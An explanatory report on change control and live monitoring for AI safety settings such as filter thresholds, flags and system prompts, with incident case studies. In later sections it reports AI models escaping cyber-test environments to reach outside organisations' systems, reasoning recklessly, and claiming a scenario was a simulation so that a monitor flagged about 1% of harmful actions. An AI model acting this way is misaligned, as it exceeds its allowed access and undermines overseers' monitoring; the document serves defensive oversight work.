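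**Inventory.** The company needs a list of the settings that can affect a safety control. CM-3, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, also starts by requiring an organisation to determine and document which types of change it will control. Because `harm_threshold` is on the list, the experiment platform rejects the request and sends the engineer to the safety process. If the setting were missing, none of the later steps would happen.

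People are bad at keeping such lists. Meta, Facebook's parent company, once asked each service's owners to list the settings whose changes should trigger a test. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer explains that these lists were hard to compile and soon went out of date, partly because a service may use a shared library that reads settings of its own. Meta now tracks which services actually read each setting. A record like that would identify the homework app at once, but it wouldn't show that temperature can weaken refusals, so people still have to add some settings based on tests and past incidents.

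Each setting on the list needs a **named owner** who is responsible for both the harmful requests the filter misses and the complaints it causes. The owner of `harm_threshold`, who should know that the suspension software counts the filter's flags, may stop the experiment at this step.

**Impact analysis.** NIST's control CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy impact of a change before making it, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CM-4*. This includes working out how the change might affect existing controls, according to NIST's discussion of CM-4, quoted by Open Security Architecture. A company that considered only security and privacy could still approve a change that leaks no data but makes its AI system produce more weapons instructions, so its analysis should also cover harmful output.

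NIST gives more detailed advice in SP 800-128, Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues' *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*, first published in 2011 and updated in 2019. The original edition included a sample change request, a template for the impact analysis and a charter for the board that approves changes, according to NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011).

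On the company's form, the engineer has to list the services that read the value and the safety controls that use it, estimate how many more harmful requests will get through, and explain how to undo the change. While listing the services, the engineer finds that the homework app reads the value too. To estimate the increase in harmful requests, the engineer runs old test prompts through the filter and finds that misses would rise from 5% to 15%. The engineer then narrows the request to a threshold of 0.60 for medical questions from adults in the chat assistant.

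The approver should be independent, meaning someone who gains nothing if the experiment succeeds. After seeing the estimate of extra misses, this person can ask, for example, whether "medical questions" includes questions about growing dangerous bacteria. In this case it does, so the engineer excludes those questions.

**Tests.** The safety regression test then runs for every group of users, with the exact values that will go live. In the test, an account with no recorded age gets the looser threshold, because the rule excludes only users known to be under 18. The owner and the approver both missed this when they read the request.

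A **staged rollout**, which Facebook's engineers called canary testing, tries a new configuration on some servers before releasing it to all of them. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the configuration goes to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands, and it fails the test if users of those servers click noticeably less than other users. According to @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, Meta's last check before full release is to try a new value in one randomly chosen data centre region out of more than 20.

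These checks are good at catching crashes but would probably miss a weaker filter, because so few harmful requests reach a small rollout stage. The team should also send its test prompts to the servers that have the new value. If the filter's miss rate rose from 5% to 15%, a set of 300 prompts would produce about 45 misses instead of 15.

**Automatic rollback.** *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares servers that have received a change with similar servers that haven't. If a check fails, most of Meta's deployment systems automatically restore the previous version. The author of a check can also specify what happens when data are missing. For a safety measure, missing data should count as a failure. Otherwise, a flag like Anthropic's, which stopped both blocking and logging, could pass the check.

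**Expiry date.** After two weeks, the old threshold returns unless somebody makes a new request. Each server should be able to enforce the date itself. Facebook's servers kept a copy of their configuration on disk and could go on using it even if the whole configuration system failed. That keeps a site running, but a server that has lost contact with the system would never receive an instruction to end the experiment. If the end date is part of the stored value, the server can end the experiment without that instruction.

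**Audit record.** CM-3 requires organisations to document their decisions about changes and to keep the records for a period they choose. A useful record contains the old and new values, the reason, the analysis, the test results and the approver's name. If account suspensions drop during the experiment, an investigator can use the record to find the cause in minutes. Facebook automated part of this search. Maurer explains in *Fail at Scale* that when a request caused an error, the company's tools listed any recently changed settings that the request had read.

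### Limits built into the software

A busy person can skip or rush many of these steps. Some limits work even when nobody is paying attention.

One safeguard is to keep experiments and safety settings in separate namespaces, which are groups of setting names with their own permissions. The experiment platform can write to names that begin with `experiment/` but not to those that begin with `safety/`, and the filter reads its threshold only from `safety/`. The engineer's original request would then have failed even without an inventory check, if someone had put the threshold under `safety/`.

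Different write permissions within one configuration system are enough for this. Tang and colleagues argue for a single foundation under all uses of configuration, and Maurer reports that a common system lets a company apply the same protections everywhere. The safety group should also include the settings for logs and alarms. At Facebook, configuration controlled which monitoring data the company collected, what counted as an anomaly and whom the system alerted, so a change there could suppress the warning about a change somewhere else.

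Validation is another limit. Facebook's configuration compiler checked new values against rules before anyone could release them. A simple rule catches typos such as 5.0 instead of 0.50. A stricter rule that allows only values from 0.40 to 0.60 for the current version of the classifier would reject the engineer's 0.70. Rules can also cover combinations of settings. A rule that no request may skip both blocking and logging would have rejected Anthropic's flag, and one requiring a safety flag with no value to leave the filter on would prevent unsafe defaults.

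*Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) distinguishes tools that use written rules from tools that infer them. Somebody has to think of each written rule. A tool that infers rules saves that work, but if it learns from existing configurations, it may treat a long-standing mistake as normal. For example, if contractors' traffic has skipped the filter for several months, the tool could learn that it always does.

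A floor is a minimum level of protection that an experiment can raise but not lower. Since a lower threshold is stricter, the rule for the filter is:

t_used = min(t_safety, t_experiment)

With a safety threshold of 0.50, an engineer who requests 0.40 for an experiment gets 0.40, and one who requests 0.70 gets 0.50. The platform should tell the engineer when it replaces the requested value. If it silently uses 0.50, the experiment will show no difference between the groups, and the team may conclude that the threshold doesn't affect false refusals.

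The equivalent rule for an on/off safeguard is that it runs if either the safety setting or the experiment turns it on. Anyone whose experiment needs a looser filter has to ask the safety owner to lower the floor, for particular users and a limited time.

A floor works only for a setting that reliably makes the system safer when moved in one direction. Temperature and reasoning effort don't qualify, because lowering either can make a model refuse more in some cases and less in others. A system prompt has no scale on which to set a floor, so engineers have to rely on the safety test for prompt changes. When engineers retrain the classifier, a floor of 0.50 may no longer give the same protection unless they also recalibrate the scores.

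Finally, an exemption should name the people or accounts it covers, the safeguard it relaxes, the reason and the end date. A rule that exempts "internal" traffic does none of this. If Anthropic's exemption had required a list of names and expired every 90 days, somebody would have had to add about 50,000 contractors to the list and renew the exemption three times during the gap. People might still have added the whole group at once and renewed the exemption out of habit, but each renewal would have been a chance to ask who these users were.

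Anthropic already had a stricter system for access to its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation, and how their access ends automatically. The same document describes vetting and continued monitoring for outside organisations exempted from some classifier actions, but no end date for the exemptions. It also lists "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the company's next steps. Anthropic published the document in May 2025, the month the contractor gap began.

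### How well Facebook's system has worked

Changes probably cause many failures. Maurer reports that Facebook had substantially fewer incidents at weekends, when traffic was steady but staff made fewer changes. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were the week of Christmas and the week when employees were supposed to be writing reviews of their colleagues.

The evidence that change control prevents those failures is weaker. In 2015 Facebook already had validation, code review, automated tests and canaries. *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, Continuous Delivery 2.0's second-hand summary of the 2015 paper, reports that configuration management still played a part in 16% of high-impact incidents over three months. A check that the author of a change can override alone is only a warning. In one case, an engineer ignored a canary's rejection and caused crashes.

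Meta later doubled the number of services whose canaries run automatically. The @Scale article reports that the proportion of large problems triggered by configuration changes then tended to fall, but it gives no figures, and Meta was introducing other protections at the same time. KL and colleagues report that every code and configuration change now has to pass their health checks. The checks' false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, and two senior engineers who classified 500 failures broadly confirmed the figure. The paper does not report how many bad changes the checks miss. It also concerns reliability, and an assistant can run reliably with a weakened filter.

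### What AI companies say they have changed

xAI's prompts for Grok are a useful case because the company has had to explain them repeatedly. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users found the line in Grok's system prompt, which was open to them, and xAI removed it. The edit biased Grok's answers about two public figures, but nobody reported that it had affected a filter.

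Babuschkin said the system was working as it should. He was right that openness had exposed the change, but it did so only after the change went live. He also explained that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Culture is a poor safeguard against a well-meaning newcomer's mistakes, and a required second approval would have worked even if the employee didn't know the culture.

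By May 2025, xAI did have a review process for Grok's prompt, but the company acknowledged that someone had circumvented it. In a statement on 15 May, xAI said that an unauthorised edit early the previous day had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI promised stricter review, publication of the prompts, and a team on duty at all hours to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

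These measures did not prevent the July 2025 failure. A round-the-clock team should have noticed the antisemitic replies sooner, but outsiders don't know whether xAI had set it up by then. The stricter review may have stopped other unauthorised edits that nobody heard about. No public evidence directly shows that the promised checks work.

Anthropic also announced new controls in April 2026, after the quality problems with Claude Code. It promised to test every change to that product's system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It has also added guidance to limit changes meant for one model to that model. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

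Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that "could trade off against intelligence", with a soak period in which staff watch the change before releasing it more widely. This is a sensible response to a loss of quality, but it might not cover a change that made the assistant more intelligent and less safe.

The post describes one small test of automated code review. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code that had deleted Claude's reasoning, along with the other code needed to understand it. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on the newer Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but it was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the post doesn't report how many false alarms the newer reviewer raises. The other measures were too new for Anthropic to report results.

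### Urgent fixes and routine approvals

The main objection to change control is that approvals slow down urgent safety fixes. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* lists initial setup and emergencies as the two most common occasions for configuring a system. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce sycophancy, and waiting for a scheduled committee meeting would have delayed that fix.

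Waiting for people delays a change more than automated checks do. At Facebook in 2015, a canary test took about ten minutes, and the new value then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds. A company can shorten the wait for people by treating changes that tighten a safety setting differently from changes that loosen it.

| Change | Before it goes live | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
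| Tightens a filter or restores a safeguard | One person on call; automatic validation | Review the next day |
| Loosens a filter | Full process | Returns to the old value on a fixed date |
| Exempts named users | Full process, plus vetting of the users | Ends on a fixed date unless renewed |
| Has no clear direction, such as a new prompt | Full process, with the safety test as the main evidence | Staff watch a staged rollout |

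Tightening can do harm too, because it blocks more harmless requests and can bury serious cases in the reviewers' queue under new flags, so somebody should review an emergency change the next day. The change should also be quick to undo, because the person on call would hesitate to tighten anything if a return to the approved threshold counted as loosening and took a week.

Sometimes the urgent fix is to loosen a control, for example when a faulty filter blocks every request. The company then needs an emergency procedure that lets two people relax the filter for an hour while the logs stay on. Relaxing the filter would still be risky for the most dangerous subjects, where it may be better to leave the service down.

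The other half of the objection, that approvals become routine, is probably more serious. If a company makes 1,000 configuration changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, it needs about 21 full-time reviewers, and they will soon approve almost anything. If only the 1% of changes that involve safety-relevant settings need review, the work takes less than two hours a day. The inventory therefore protects reviewers' attention, and one that listed every setting would be nearly as bad as none. Automated tools made 39% of Facebook's configuration submissions, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0, so floors and write permissions have to apply to software accounts as well as people.

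Automated checks can lose their effect in a similar way. KL and colleagues found that owners learn to ignore a check that often fires for no reason. Adding checks makes this worse, as it does with guardrail metrics. In an invented example from the @Scale article, a safe change passes three checks 86% of the time but six checks only 23% of the time. Dropping the least reliable of the six raises the pass rate to 76%.

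Meta finds unreliable checks by running them on a setting that no service reads, so any failure must be a false alarm. It skips checks that fail too often, and has seen one large problem that a skipped check might have caught. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for reliability. But skipping a safety check lets a change through without that check, so an AI company would do better to have a person examine the change while someone repairs the check.

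### What the law says about changed settings

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" after it is on the market or in use. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification can take on the provider's legal duties.

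The definition doesn't distinguish settings from code. If an employer used a high-risk AI system to screen job applicants, changing its threshold could qualify if the change affected the system's compliance and the provider had not planned and assessed it in advance. Many chat assistants are not high-risk under the Act, so these rules wouldn't apply to them. The main duties for high-risk systems also haven't started. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

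The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter covers only models that pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risk. Signatories agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. The examples include a material change in the model's capabilities from using more computing power when it runs, so a large increase in reasoning effort might count. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. The code doesn't require an update every time someone changes a threshold or flag.

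California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is big enough to need a report. The law doesn't mention thresholds or feature flags, and it leaves much of that decision to the companies.

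SB 53 may affect settings more through another requirement, that the largest developers follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer commits in its framework to a filter against biological weapons and a flag turns that filter off, the developer could be in breach even though the model hasn't changed. It might not have to report the fault, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers certain serious harms and certain kinds of deception by a model, but not a safeguard that someone switches off by mistake if no harm results.

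## How is a silent regression noticed once it is live?

Some faulty settings will reach users despite tests and approvals, and many cause no crashes or complaints. Staff have to detect these from measurements of the live system. The obvious measurement is the number of requests a filter blocks, but a change in that number is hard to interpret.

If blocks fall by a third in a week, people may have made fewer harmful requests, someone may have raised the threshold, or the filter may have stopped running for some users. The company may also have intended the fall, as when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless requests. Other measurements can distinguish between these causes.

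| Why blocks fell | Share of requests checked | Test requests that the filter should block | Harm among requests that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less misuse | Same | All blocked | Same or lower |
| Higher threshold | Same | Some get through | Higher |
| Filter off for some users | Lower | All get through for those users | Higher |
| More precise classifier | Same | All blocked | Same |

Published totals have the same limitation. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026. That total depends on both how much of this material users uploaded and how much of it the detectors checked, and a reader can't separate the two.

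### Coverage, group by group

Coverage is the number of requests that received a verdict from the filter, divided by the number that should have received one. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000,000 requests a day, and teachers trying out a classroom version send 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. A flag meant for another product reaches the teachers and turns off their filter. If the filter normally blocks 1% of requests in every group, the daily figures change like this:

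| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 100% | 99.5% |
| Coverage for the teachers | 100% | 0% |
| Requests blocked | about 10,000 | about 9,950 |

The daily number of blocks varies by chance by about 100 in either direction, so nobody would notice a fall of 50. Overall coverage would still be 99.5%, so an alarm set for anything below 99% would never go off. Someone looking at the chart might assume that checks were slow that day and more of them than usual timed out.

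The fault shows up quickly on a chart that covers only the teachers, who send a request every 17 seconds on average. If 99.9% of their requests normally get a verdict and failures are independent, the chance that three in a row get no verdict is about one in a billion. An alarm triggered by three missing verdicts in a row could therefore catch the fault within about a minute, whereas an A/B test needs hundreds of thousands of conversations to detect a doubling of rare harm.

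The team has to count requests somewhere other than in the filter's log. If the flag turns off logging along with blocking, as Anthropic's did for its contractors, the log will contain 995,000 requests and 995,000 verdicts, so coverage will appear to be 100%. Billing records or the servers that run the model are better sources because they count every answer, whatever the filter does.

The team also has to choose the right groups. It could calculate coverage separately for each product, user type, app version and flag value. Requests with no label should form their own group, since the missing label may be why they skipped the filter.

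### Test requests that the filter must block

Full coverage means the filter gave a verdict on every request, but the verdicts may be wrong. To check them, the team can regularly test the live system with requests that the filter must always block. These requests should do no harm if the filter fails. For example, a request might ask how to make a nerve agent with an invented name from ingredients that don't exist, and the system could discard any answer.

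An obvious test request that scores 0.95 will reveal that the filter is off, but the team also needs one that normally scores 0.55 to detect that someone has raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. Running one test every ten minutes in each of 40 groups would add 5,760 requests a day, a tiny load for a service that handles a million.

The test accounts need some care:

- They must look like ordinary accounts in each group. An account marked "internal" may be exempt from the filter, or may still have a filter when real users have lost theirs.
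- The software that suspends accounts after three flags has to leave them alone, but that exemption must not extend to the filter.
- The wording should vary. If the system stores verdicts for text it has seen before, a repeated request can pass the test even though the classifier has crashed.

A company can test other barriers the same way. If a test environment should have no internet access, software inside it can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it connects.

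### Flag rates that are too low

Each group's flag rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The teachers should trigger about 50 blocks a day, and that number will rarely fall below 30 or rise above 70 by chance. A day with none would be clear evidence of a fault. A group that sends only 100 requests a day should trigger about one block a day and will have none on 37% of days, so the team would have to wait a week or more before drawing a conclusion.

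The limits should reflect what each group does. Many of Anthropic's contractors did red-teaming, so a lower limit for that group would probably have raised an alarm on the first day.

A person should reset the limits, and only after a change with a known explanation, such as the retraining of the Fable 5 classifier. If software recalculated them from recent traffic, a flag rate of zero would soon fall within the limits.

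### Checking what the filter let through

Reviewers also need to examine requests that the filter passed. A small random sample is of little use when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a service that receives 100 harmful requests a day, a working filter misses 5 and a filter that is off misses all 100. Among 10,000 passed requests, a reviewer would find an average of 0.05 harmful ones if the filter is working and one if it is off. A better method is to run a second classifier over most of the passed traffic, without making users wait, and have reviewers read what it flags. Reviewers can also take extra samples from small groups and from requests that scored just below the threshold.

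The second check should share as little as possible with the first, including flags, logs and training data. It also shouldn't rely on explanations from the model it is checking. Anthropic tried one of its monitors on a transcript in which a model had taken harmful actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of them, because it also read the model's reasoning, in which the model claimed that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

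Evidence from a different part of the system can be very effective at revealing a silent regression. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered unauthorised behaviour by agents in its cyber tests in July 2026. Its security team noticed anonymised internet traffic leaving the institute's network and contained the incident within about an hour. The tests ran over four days, so that hour may not include the time before anyone noticed the traffic.

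### Linking each answer to its settings

Staff often can't tell from an alarm what caused the problem. To find the cause, they need to know which configuration produced each response. The system can store a short record with every response, containing the versions of the model, system prompt and classifier, the flag values, the threshold, the decoding parameters, and whether the check finished. At 200 bytes each, a million records a day take up 73 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

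If all the answers without a verdict have the same flag value, engineers can identify that flag as a likely cause within minutes. They can later use the same records to list every affected answer.

Engineers can see the symptoms of a fault for months without finding its cause, as happened at Facebook. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on an internal report, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021. Facebook's system should have reduced the reach of posts from repeat offenders, a practice called downranking. It was distributing them instead, and views of those accounts' posts rose by as much as 30%. The engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

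The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Meta called it a software bug, and nobody has reported that a changed setting caused it. The fault also affected the downranking of probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, but not the deletion of posts that broke the rules.

Meta disputed how serious the fault was. It acknowledged five occasions of "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". In a statement to Protocol, it accused The Verge of vastly overstating the problem, arguing that most posts are not eligible for downranking and that other protections still worked (*Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug*, 2022). Carpenter complained that Meta's spokesman offered no data to support this (*Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, 2022).

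The internal report's figure of up to half of News Feed views exposed to potential "integrity risks" may be compatible with Meta's reply. Half of all views could have passed through the faulty ranking while only a few involved a post that it should have demoted. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter. Meta published figures on how common some kinds of violation were, but, as Protocol pointed out, a rise in violent posts could have come from the bug or from Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

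Downranking failures are especially hard to notice because the posts are allowed on the site, so seeing one doesn't indicate a fault. A live test could compare the ranking of identical posts from an account that Facebook should demote and an ordinary account, and raise an alarm if both ranked equally.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Without good signals, a company may have to search old records to learn whether a control was working. Anthropic did this in 2026 for its cyber evaluations, which measure how well its models can attack computer systems. The models work in test environments that usually have no internet access.

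Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left some machines connected to the internet in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a partner company. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection.

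Anthropic reviewed its evaluation runs only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The review began two days later and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems, the earliest in April.

The review had missed some transcripts. Anthropic writes that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

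Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and some from training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is a useful but limited check on the search, because a search that misses a third of all incidents would still find all four about a fifth of the time. The company could measure the miss rate better by adding a few hundred artificial transcripts with known signs of internet access and counting how many the search finds.

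### One barrier where there are usually several

The open connection did more damage because Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, though the models still had their safety training. Anthropic removes these safeguards for a good reason, to measure what a model can do. It later ran its cyber classifiers on three of the incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. But they triggered near the start, probably on the instructions for the exercise itself, so leaving them on would have prevented the evaluation.

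Suppose an environment has an open connection in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the usual safeguards stop 95% of the harmful actions that follow. At most 1 run in 20,000 then causes outside harm. Without those safeguards, up to 1 in 1,000 does. The configuration error is just as common, but each instance is 20 times as likely to cause outside harm.

Anyone who removes one safeguard needs to check the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

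Anthropic has since built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also asked outside testers who work with reduced cyber safeguards to follow several new practices:

- Block every outside connection except the one to the model, and verify this before each evaluation.
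- Have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, before the real runs begin.
- State in the prompt what the model may and may not access.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

These measures still depend on people taking warnings seriously. In its separate checks on training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

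### After the discovery

Restoring the control is the most urgent step, but staff should first save a copy of the live settings, because the repair will overwrite evidence of what went wrong. If they can't repair the control quickly, they can stop the traffic that depends on it, as Anthropic did when it halted all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review. After the repair, they can send test requests to confirm that the control works again for every group.

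Next, the company has to work out who was exposed. It should list everyone who could reach the unprotected system, including software and people with borrowed access keys. The list should start from the last time the company can prove that the control worked, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. At Facebook, those two dates could have been more than two years apart.

The company then searches its past records. If it has configuration records, it can search only the affected answers. Otherwise it has to guess where the problem might be, as Anthropic did with its first 141,006 runs.

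The company also has to correct any safety claims that relied on the control. Anthropic did so when it raised its February risk rating after finding the contractor gap. The company has to correct internal results too, because an A/B test or flag-rate baseline from the affected period may be useless.

The first explanation may also need correcting, because finding a misconfigured setting can make people stop looking for other causes. In July, Anthropic described the evaluation incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in biased and reckless ways, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

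Disclosure should begin with the people affected. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days before it published its account. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Publishing quickly let other companies check their own systems sooner, but also meant publishing an incomplete count. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a follow-up letter asking what the 141,006 runs covered and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A company can avoid some of this trouble by stating in its first announcement which records it has searched and which it hasn't.

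Legal duties to report incidents give companies little reason to search for them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out is expensive. Requiring coverage records would at least make it harder for companies to remain unaware of incidents.

### What a company may no longer have, or may not read

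Anthropic could search its evaluation transcripts freely because they came from its own tests. But a company may have promised to delete customers' conversations after a month or never to store them, and an order to stop deleting records preserves only those that still exist when the order is given.

Keeping full records for years would make these searches easier, but it would also expose users' private conversations to thieves, courts and curious employees. Configuration records are a reasonable compromise because they need no conversation text and can therefore be kept longer, though they should not identify users more precisely than necessary. They would show how many requests went unchecked and in which groups, but not what people asked.

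If the conversations still exist, searching them can intrude on many innocent people. Anthropic's first scan picked out about 1.9% of transcripts. At that rate, a search of 10 million customer conversations would send 190,000 to a second stage, nearly all of them harmless. Software can do most of that reading, so staff need to see only the few that remain. A suspected leak of weapons instructions may justify such a search, but a faulty profanity filter almost certainly doesn't.

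If the company never stores a customer's conversations, staff can't search them later for a fault they missed at the time. Traffic from these customers therefore needs coverage alarms and live test requests more than any other traffic does.
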